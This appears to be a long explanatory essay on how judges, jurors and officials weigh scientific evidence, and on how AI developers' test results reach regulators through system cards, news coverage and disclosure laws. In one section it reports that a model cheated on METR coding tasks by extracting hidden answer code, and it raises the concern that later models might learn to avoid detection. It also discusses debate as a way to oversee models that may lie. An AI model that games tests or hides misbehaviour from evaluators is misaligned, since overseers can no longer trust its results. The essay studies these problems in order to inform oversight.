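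Relying on credentials may have been reasonable. A juror who can't follow two experts has some reason to prefer the one with the better record, and Goldman's criteria include that record. Being swayed by jargon is harder to defend. Four graduate students in molecular biology had confirmed that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information, yet the distinguished expert was more persuasive when he used the technical version, which people found harder to understand. A company might gain the same advantage by sending a ministry two hundred pages of virology.

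Jurors also miss flaws that they could have noticed. In 2009, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez had community members judge testimony about a study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men treat women. In the valid version of the study, some men saw sexualised advertisements, others saw ordinary ones, and then a woman interviewed each man. In one flawed version, all the men saw the sexualised advertisements, so there was no comparison group. In another, one woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualised advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest, so the men might have been reacting to the interviewer. In a third, the interviewer knew what each man had seen. The community members rated the study without a comparison group lower than the valid one, but did not notice the other two problems. Their verdicts did not differ between versions.

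A trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory could easily have a similar flaw. If the group without AI had a more patient supervisor, it might do as well as the group with AI, even though the model had helped that group. An official who read that "there was no difference between the groups" would probably not think to ask about supervisors.

### Real juries

Experiments make jurors look worse than studies of real trials do. Valerie Hans, who has studied juries for decades, reviews both kinds of research in *Juries Judging Science* (2025). In the classic study by Kalven and Zeisel, judges who presided over jury trials recorded the verdict they would have reached. They agreed with the jury in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. When judge and jury disagreed, the evidence was usually ambiguous enough to justify either verdict.

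Hans acknowledges that a jury can agree with a judge and still be wrong. Some of the agreement would also occur by chance. If a judge and a jury each convicted 80% of defendants at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A more telling result from the surveys of judges is that judges and juries disagreed about equally often in simple and complex trials. If jurors gave bad verdicts because they misunderstood complex evidence, one would expect more disagreement in complex trials, unless judges made the same mistakes, for example by also trusting the more impressive expert.

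Researchers in Arizona filmed real juries deliberating in 50 civil cases, which gave them unusually direct evidence. Arizona also lets jurors question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% were about credentials or experience and a third were about what had caused the injury or loss. Credentials may still have influenced the jurors, since the lawyers would already have presented them. But in the filmed discussions, the jurors argued about the content of the testimony and tried to work out whether it was accurate. Those who understood it best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

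Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined 13 complex jury trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, on subjects such as water pollution and asbestos. He considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In the asbestos case, the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. The plaintiffs' expert had told jurors that the disease was progressive, and the defence had called nobody to explain that its course varies. In the pollution case, the jury misunderstood a confusing question on the verdict form, and the judge's explanation didn't help.

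The asbestos jury reasoned sensibly from what it had heard, but nobody had told it the fact that mattered. An official who has heard only from the company is in the same position by default. The wording of a question misled the other jury, and "Did the model reach the threshold?" could mislead an official in the same way.

Lempert also describes a trade secrets case in which the jurors didn't understand the chemistry but their preferred verdicts were mostly sensible, because a fair outcome didn't require a scientist's understanding of it. This is encouraging for decisions that depend on something a layperson can judge, such as whether a company kept its promises, but less so for the official's decision, which depends on what the biology test showed.

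### Officials and politicians

Unlike jurors, ministers and civil servants often have a policy to defend. In 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues published experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw figures on how satisfied users were with two providers of a public service and had to say which provider did better. Some saw neutral labels for the providers, while others saw that one was public and the other private. Politicians who knew this were more likely to misread the figures when the correct answer went against their views on private provision.

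The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but it increased it, possibly because a longer set of figures gives people more to choose from. The task took only a few minutes and nothing depended on the answer, so politicians might be more careful with a real decision, although they would also be under more political pressure. The politicians could read the figures well when they had no preferred answer, so ignorance of statistics doesn't explain the result, and a course in statistics might not fix it.

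In a study that Hans describes, law students and state court judges rated death penalty research as better when its results matched their own attitudes. Two ministers, one who has promised to attract AI companies and one who has promised to control them, may therefore read the same system card differently even if both try to be fair.

In a 2023 paper, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank changed their minds. The participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw results from studies of it, and then estimated the effect again. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, so a rough estimate from a small study moved them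 almost as much as a precise one.

Both habits would be dangerous in a safety regulator. An official who overreacts to good news will become too confident after a pass and not worried enough after a fail. An official who ignores precision will treat "no significant effect" among 153 participants as though it came from 15,000. However, the people studied were judging programmes that many of them wanted to succeed. Someone whose job is to prevent harm might hope less for a good result, or even overreact to a bad one.

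In experiments published in 2024, Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US federal government employees how much various public programmes were worth. The employees' valuations rose much less than they should have when a programme reached more people or did more for each person. Toma and Bell then tested two aids, a side-by-side display of two programmes and a calculator that turned a programme's cost and reach into a common measure. Each aid made the valuations more sensitive to what the programme achieved.

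This result is encouraging because the aids changed only how the officials saw the information and required no course in statistics. But the officials were told how large the effects were and did not have to judge the quality of the research behind them. A side-by-side display of two companies' biology tests would help the official only if the tests were comparable, and AI developers' methods often aren't.

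### A court for scientific questions

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that governments set up a science court to hear the scientific part of a policy dispute. Advocates would argue each side, and scientists from outside the disputed field would judge between them, so that elected officials would not have to settle the science themselves. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, mentions two questions suggested early on for the court: whether supersonic passenger aircraft would damage the ozone layer, and how quickly to cut car emissions. Kantrowitz wanted to give policymakers more accurate information and to stop scientists from making policy and politicians from hiding behind scientists.

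The plan assumes that someone can separate the facts from the policy. The philosopher Cranor argues that this is difficult and often impossible for toxic chemicals. Suppose that 4 of 50 rats exposed to a chemical get tumours and none of 50 unexposed rats do. If the chemical were harmless and four of the hundred rats were going to get tumours anyway, all four would be in the exposed group about 6% of the time. A court would report a significant effect if it accepted any figure below 10%, but not if it required one below 5%, the usual convention in research. The choice of threshold depends on whether it is worse to restrict a harmless chemical or to allow a dangerous one.

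Research scientists usually guard more carefully against reporting an effect that doesn't exist, because they don't want to add false findings to the literature. Public health agencies have more reason to worry about missing a real effect. If a science court used research standards and reported no significant effect, an official might conclude that the chemical was safe.

The court could avoid such choices by reporting only the numbers of tumours, but Cranor thinks this would be of little use to policymakers. If the court had to be unanimous about a disputed chemical, it might only be able to report that there was no agreed evidence of how dangerous small doses were. That finding seems more useful than he allows, because a minister who had to publish it could no longer claim that the science had settled the matter. Preventing such claims was one of Kantrowitz's aims.

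Cranor's objection also applies to AI, since somebody has to choose the threshold and decide how much evidence is enough to say a model is below it. But a science court might do well with narrower questions, such as whether the testers gave the model the tools a real user would have, or whether a particular benchmark had leaked into the model's training data. Two informed advocates could argue about those without first agreeing on how much risk is tolerable.

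### Debates between AI models

If AI models come to know more than the people supervising them, those people will need some way to judge answers they can't check. In 2018, AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of the adversarial hearing in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The researchers hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

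In the best-known test, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read. Two AI models that had read it argued for opposing answers. They could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. When weaker AI models acted as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

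A gain of 28 percentage points is large, but the task was unusually favourable. The right answer was in the story, and a genuine quotation was often enough to show it. The official has no text that contains the right answer, because a quotation from the company's report proves only that the company wrote it. Khan's models were also much less capable than current ones, and today's debaters could be better at exposing errors or at defending them.

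Other experiments were less successful. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges short human-written debates, also about texts they had not read in full, and found that the arguments did not help them answer more accurately. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported a more worrying problem from human debates about difficult physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater could be confident that the mistake was there but unable to find it. The judge then couldn't tell whether the honest debater was right or was just refusing to accept a good argument. A company could unintentionally make a safety argument with a mistake that is just as hard to find, if the argument was long enough.

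In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate did better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, as with mathematics problems, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that debate helps mostly by revealing hidden information. Debate might therefore help an official learn what the company left off its page, but help less with a result that the official already has and can't interpret.

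In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied a subject closer to public policy. They asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants were more accurate after hearing two AI models argue opposite sides than after consulting a single AI adviser. The gain was smaller for the sceptics so, as with the Danish politicians, the people who most needed to change their minds benefited less from the evidence.

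### Training, discussion and format

Scientific training helps judges spot some faults in a study but not others. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded one lower. But the trained judges were no better at assessing the study without a control group or the one open to experimenter bias.

Even people who recognise better research may not use it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed invented criminal cases to laypeople and people with doctorates, with about 90 people in each of four groups. Each case came with a summary of research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Both laypeople and those with doctorates had more confidence in studies of about 1,000 people than in studies of about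 10. Only those with doctorates rated replications and meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, above a single original study. But these differences in the research did not affect how guilty participants thought the suspect was. The cases were short and written, participants did not discuss them, and the other facts may have mattered more. Still, an official could correctly rate a company's test as weak and then make the same decision as if it had been strong. One safeguard is to write down, before seeing the result, which decisions a weak test would not be enough to justify.

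Discussion seems to help people who start out knowing less. Hans and her colleagues showed mock jurors a trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA from hairs. Jurors with less formal education understood less of the science before deliberating and gained the most from it. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), students judged a case in which one expert relied on good research and the other on bad. Students judging alone did better if a lawyer had pointed out the flaws in the weaker research. In groups, students who already favoured the better expert were more likely to win over the rest if they also talked about the experts' credentials. Talking about credentials can therefore help a group, but it might also help someone who had picked the wrong expert to persuade the others.

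In the study of DNA evidence, decision checklists and notebooks with the experts' slides and a glossary also improved understanding. Taking notes and asking questions did not, though Hans says they often do, and the video lasted only an hour. Tables can prevent some mistakes with numbers, such as when a juror hears that 1% of people would match a DNA sample by chance and concludes that there is a 99% chance that the defendant is guilty. The official who mistook a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model for a 10% chance of danger made the same kind of mistake.

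Consulting an opposing expert is riskier. Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert even when the first expert's research was good. In Mitchell and Garrett's study of fingerprint evidence, an opposing expert who said that the print was too poor to use, or that it excluded the defendant, cancelled out the prosecution's evidence. An expert who discussed the method's error rates had less effect. An official who consults a critic of the company should therefore ask for a specific fault in the test at issue, since general doubts about AI evaluations would count equally against a good test and a bad one.

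### How much of this applies to a regulator

None of these people had to decide how much a developer's null result shows, as the official must. Judges come closest in some ways, because they have authority, little scientific training, a duty to give reasons and access to expert help. But they normally hear from two sides, while the official may hear from only one. Unlike the judges in the experiments, the official can also send questions back and wait for answers. Jurors have no staff and can't choose their advisers, but a committee of legislators might resemble a jury in how its members learn from one another.

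The federal employees in Toma and Bell's experiments and the Danish politicians most resemble the people who would decide about an AI model, though neither group was judging safety. The people who judged AI debates are the least like a regulator, because they had no responsibility for the outcome and the researchers already knew the right answer.

With those limits, the evidence suggests that the official can probably follow a clear argument between two informed sides and see that a large study is better than a tiny one. The official is much less likely to notice a confound, use an error rate correctly, or recognize when they lack the knowledge to judge. The official would be sensible to give those tasks to someone else, and to ask the government virologist and a statistician to list the faults they looked for in the test as well as the ones they found.

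## In what form do AI test results reach regulators and policymakers?

The psychologists tested judges and jurors by giving them a description of a study and asking them to assess it. Officials who deal with AI models seldom get such a direct account of a test. By the time a result reaches a minister, several people have shortened it, each deciding what to leave out.

### From the transcript to the briefing

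The results of an AI model test start as transcripts, the full record of what the testers asked and what the model answered. The transcripts may run to thousands of pages, but most decision-makers see only a few sentences at the end of the process.

| Step | What it contains | Who decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Everything the model wrote during the test | The testers, who choose the tasks, the version of the model and the number of attempts |
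| Scores | One or a few numbers for each test | Whoever wrote the marking scheme |
| Judgement | Whether the model has reached a threshold | The developer, which usually also wrote the threshold |
| System card | Selected results, with reasons | The developer |
| Summary or launch announcement | The main conclusions and safeguards | The developer |
| News report or briefing | A few sentences | A journalist, or the decision-maker's own staff |

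Even the scores depend on testing software, which few readers will hear about. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it updated the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test. After the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable because human experts averaged only 0.221. An official told only that one model "scored higher on virology" would therefore learn nothing from the comparison.

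Developers also differ in how much they put in a system card. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complains that Google often mentioned a test without giving the results, and that Anthropic did the same several times in a 150-page card. A short card gives a government virologist much less to check.

### The finding on Claude Opus 5.5

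Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Under its safety policy, Anthropic compares each new model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

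In the executive summary of *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic writes that it treats the model as "having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities. It describes CB-1 as relating to "non-novel weapons" and CB-2 as relating to novel ones. Someone who reads only the summary would not learn that the thresholds also concern different people. Most ministers would probably be more alarmed by the possibility that the model could help a science graduate.

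"Treats" is also weaker than "found". In the earlier card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it has assumed that the model does, to be cautious. This policy makes sense because a company that applies the safeguards anyway has less need to settle the question. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold in such cases. The official can then worry less about the biology test and more about how well the safeguards work.

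Anthropic gives two reasons in the summary for deciding against CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. The summary doesn't list those weaknesses, so readers have to look them up in the card for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but without the safeguards.

These are the main results in that card. They belong to Mythos 5.1, not to Opus 5.5.

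| Test | What people or the model did | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Specialists played the part of attackers and rated the model's help from 0 to 4 | Biologists gave a median of 2. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0 |
| Tabletop exercise | Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, spent 16 hours planning a defence against an invented crop disease | Specialists in plant disease did slightly better than other biologists, but the graders could not reliably tell them apart |
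| Long virology tasks | The model designed the whole process of obtaining a virus | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The model answered questions that included images | 0.58, against 0.221 for experts |
| DNA screening | The model designed DNA that could pass the checks of companies that make it to order | It met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens |
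| RNA design | The model predicted how well RNA sequences would work, and designed new ones | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people on design, and above the 90th on prediction |
| Virus shells | The model predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble | Better than a standard AI model trained on proteins |

Anthropic relied on the virology and DNA tests for CB-1 and concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold. It plans to drop the DNA test because its marking scheme can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

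The last two tests in the table concern CB-2, and the model did well on both. Anthropic regards that as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient, because designing a sequence is only one early part of making a weapon. It therefore decided mainly on what people reported after working with the model. They found four weaknesses:

1. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new.
2. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, and its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them.
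3. It sometimes misreported what a published study had found.
4. It stated guesses as firm figures, and wrote plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

Users who knew the subject tended to catch the model's errors, while other users carried them into their later work. That is a good argument that the model has not reached CB-2, since it has not replaced experts if only they can catch its mistakes. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top score of 4, which means insights that few specialists could provide.

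Other results in the card suggest the opposite. In the tabletop exercise, the best team without a plant disease specialist did better on every measure than a team that had one. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise for that task. But the teams only had to write a plan, not carry it out, and a plant disease specialist is not necessarily one of the few world-leading experts CB-2 describes.

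Another problem is that red-team participants generally used an earlier version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the finished one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. The judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 still seems more likely right than wrong. But it depends on the opinions of a fairly small number of people, and such opinions can differ widely, as the chemists' scores show.

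### What happened to the doubts

Anthropic had expressed more doubt in June, when it decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. In July, it said that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, which is nearly the same wording it later used for Opus 5.5.

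The paragraph on weapons in the Opus 5.5 summary omits the June doubt, the reduced confidence in the Mythos 5.1 result, and Anthropic's statement that the remaining risk from Mythos 5.1, with safeguards, was "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic has not hidden any of this, since each card is public. But a reader would have to compare three or four long documents to see that the same short wording had sometimes been used for a close decision.

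The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on the document-tracking website ConductAtlas, CB-2 used to refer to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and later to replacing a world-leading specialist. The later definition sounds harder to meet, although Anthropic called the change a clarification. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all its models, also includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. An official comparing "not CB-2" results from one year to the next should first check that the definition has not changed.

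### What the newspapers kept

Most journalists seem to have worked from the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In it, Anthropic said that outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, had tested the model, and that it came with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. Press accounts mostly repeated those two points.

| Account | What it kept |
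|---|---|
| Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) | Biology safeguards, outside evaluators, and Anthropic's admission that tests cannot find every failure |
| Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), in Japanese | The same biology safeguards as Fable 5.1, and outside evaluators |
| Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* | Biology capabilities comparable to those of Mythos 5.1, safeguards, and outside evaluators |

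None of the three mentioned CB-1 or CB-2. Free Press Journal came closest by saying that the safeguards restrict help with biological weapons, but a reader would need to know about Mythos 5.1 to understand the comparison. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* also mentioned the outside evaluators, though it attributed Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI. The summary line Deccan Chronicle printed with a Reuters story was also about the external testing.

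Journalists had good reasons to choose as they did, since their readers wanted to know what the model costs and whether it can write software, and "CB-1" means nothing to most people. But the outside testing they kept is less informative about weapons than it seems. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, examined whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. It had access for ten business days and says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR took no payment. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

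If the minister's staff wrote a briefing from these news reports, it might say that independent experts had tested the model and that its biology safeguards were strong. The minister wouldn't learn that the company assumes that without those safeguards, the model could help a science graduate make a weapon.

A lay reader can learn from a system card what the developer worries about, what it decided and which safeguards it applied. The reader has to trust the developer about nearly everything else, including which transcripts it collected and how it marked them. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests in-house, and it paid for and wrote the card. Maier (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Both Columns, One Vendor* about the claims in the Opus 5.5 launch announcement. He says nobody outside the company can check them, though he doesn't call them dishonest.

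### Reports by government institutes

Some governments run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests models before and after release, sometimes with the safeguards turned off. It can use the same methods to compare several companies' models.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarizes its tests of more than 30 models. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but such workarounds became harder to find. For two models released six months apart, its experts needed about ten minutes to get past the biology safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. A reader who knows no virology can see from this that the safeguards improved but could still be bypassed.

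However, the report describes trends, while the official has to decide about one model. The institute also withholds details that would help an attacker, so readers must trust its account of how it ran the tests. It has no product to sell, but companies give it access to their models voluntarily, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them to keep that access in future years.

A government that tests AI models can have its own interests in the results. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The centre is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may have been sound, but an official should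 read a government's report on a foreign rival with some of the caution they would apply to a company's report on its own model.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition came out in February, reviews other people's research and doesn't test models itself. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The British government supports the work through a secretariat at the AI Security Institute, but the writers decide what the report says. They also publish a shorter summary for policymakers.

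This is probably the best place for a minister to start, because the writers have already compared conflicting studies and say where the evidence is weak. No single company chose the results. A lay reader still has to trust that the writers chose and weighed the studies well, and the writers had to rely heavily on what developers published. If a company left a test out of its system card, the writers would usually have no way to know.

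A review of a whole field also leaves out most of the detail about any one model. For example, the report's finding that several companies added biology safeguards in 2025 combines separate decisions, each based on a company's own tests and threshold. A minister cannot tell from this finding which company tested most carefully. The report came out seven months before Opus 5.5, so it could not cover that model.

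### Scorecards that grade companies

Scorecards are shorter still. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-.

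Letter grades such as C+ are easy to understand, so a legislator can see at once that the companies differ and that reviewers thought none of them was doing well. The grades also put some pressure on companies that publish very little.

But the grades are for companies and mostly reflect their policies and disclosure, so a company could earn a good grade by publishing alarming results about a dangerous model. An overall grade also hides differences between its parts that would matter a great deal to the official. A company with an A for publishing information and an F for controlling dangerous capabilities would average a C if the two counted equally, and so would a company with a C for each.

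The institute chose the indicators and paid for the work. Its leaders have publicly called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, so they may expect more of companies than other reviewers would. As with a company's report, this doesn't make the grades wrong. The official can look up the separate grades and the documents the reviewers used, and should give both more weight than the average.

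### Reports that the law requires

Until recently, a developer could decide for itself whether to publish anything. The European Union, California and New York now have rules about this.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The state's legislature amended the act in 2026 to follow California's law closely.

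| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that sign the safety chapter and have a model with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million | Large developers, defined in much the same way as in California |
| What they must write | A safety framework, and a report on each model with the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | A safety framework and model reports similar to California's |
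| Who receives more than the public | The EU's AI Office, which gets the full model report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which gets summaries of risks from models used inside the company | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | A summary, where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks | The framework and the model report | The framework and the model report |
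| What companies may withhold | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires. From the public, also sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, with a shorter limit if lives are in immediate danger |

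The AI Office gets by far the most information. A company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. Officials with no scientific training could use both the explanation and the conditions. For each relevant test, the company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and what it answered, so the regulator sees transcripts, which are the first step in the process.

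Five sample transcripts can show the office's specialists what kind of questions the testers asked, but they reveal little about rare failures. If a model gave a dangerous answer in 1% of its transcripts, five chosen at random would include no dangerous answers about 95% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself five times is 0.951). The office can ask for more samples, but someone there has to recognize when five are too few.

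Under the California law, no official automatically receives the full test results for a released model, so a legislator in Sacramento may be reading the same published report as everyone else. Developers can put the summaries the law requires in a system card. If a company removes information from a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete version for five years. Anthropic has a compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code, and it states in its system cards whether a model has reached that framework's tiers as well as Anthropic's own thresholds.

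In all three places, the developer pays for the tests and writes the report, but the laws give a lay reader more reason to believe its plainest statements. In California, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Even for a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so damage to its reputation may deter it more than the fine. An official can be fairly confident that a company ran the tests it reports under these rules. Judging whether a test was good takes someone who can interpret the results, and of the authorities in the table, only the AI Office can count on receiving them in full.

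## How can an accurate summary mislead?

California can fine a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but true statements can also mislead readers. Every summary leaves things out. A specialist often knows what is missing and allows for it, while a lay reader tends to fill the gap with an assumption. The official in the invented case might take "did not reach the threshold" to mean the model came nowhere near it, but the company could truthfully write the same words about a model that missed by one question.

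### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

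Sol made this difficult by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data) |
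|---|---|---|
| As failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures, though the largest is about 24 times the smallest. The usual rule makes sense if the question is how well the model does the work it was given. Someone worried about misuse might object that a model clever enough to find the hidden answer has shown a dangerous skill. But 270 hours doesn't measure software ability either, because a model can find the answer to a long task without being able to do the task. It is also far longer than any task that people could finish in a day.

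METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A briefing that gave the 11.3-hour figure and then the conclusion would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly assume that METR based the conclusion on that figure.

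The term "time horizon" can mislead even when the number is sound. A horizon of 11.3 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may need many more hours or far fewer. An official might think the model can work alone for 11.3 hours, but eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure is not a running time.

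A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that anyone can depend on the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, 80% of those that take two hours, and 99% of those that take five minutes. A hospital that wanted to leave the model unsupervised would care about the five-minute figure.

An official worried about misuse might care about tasks beyond the horizon, because an attacker can often try again and may need to succeed only once. If the model completed a very long task 10% of the time, and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Repetition would help less if the model always failed for the same reason, or if the attacker couldn't tell which attempt had worked.

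METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI noticed similar incidents inside the company and told METR about them, which suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If testers saw much less misbehavior in later models, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A future system card could therefore report truthfully that testers saw less cheating, and a lay reader would have no way to tell whether that was good news.

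### One benchmark, two scores

Three months later, another OpenAI model got two scores on the same benchmark on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal.

The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to retain the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

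OpenAI had complained about this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

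Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and thinks that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score shows what a model can do with the features its developer provides. An official who wants to know what the public will be able to use should look mainly at the adapter score, since OpenAI says its products use the same two settings.

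Comparing two scores can mislead when they come from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared that with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, about eight times Sol's score rather than nearly thirteen. The improvement is still huge, but the comparison exaggerated it.

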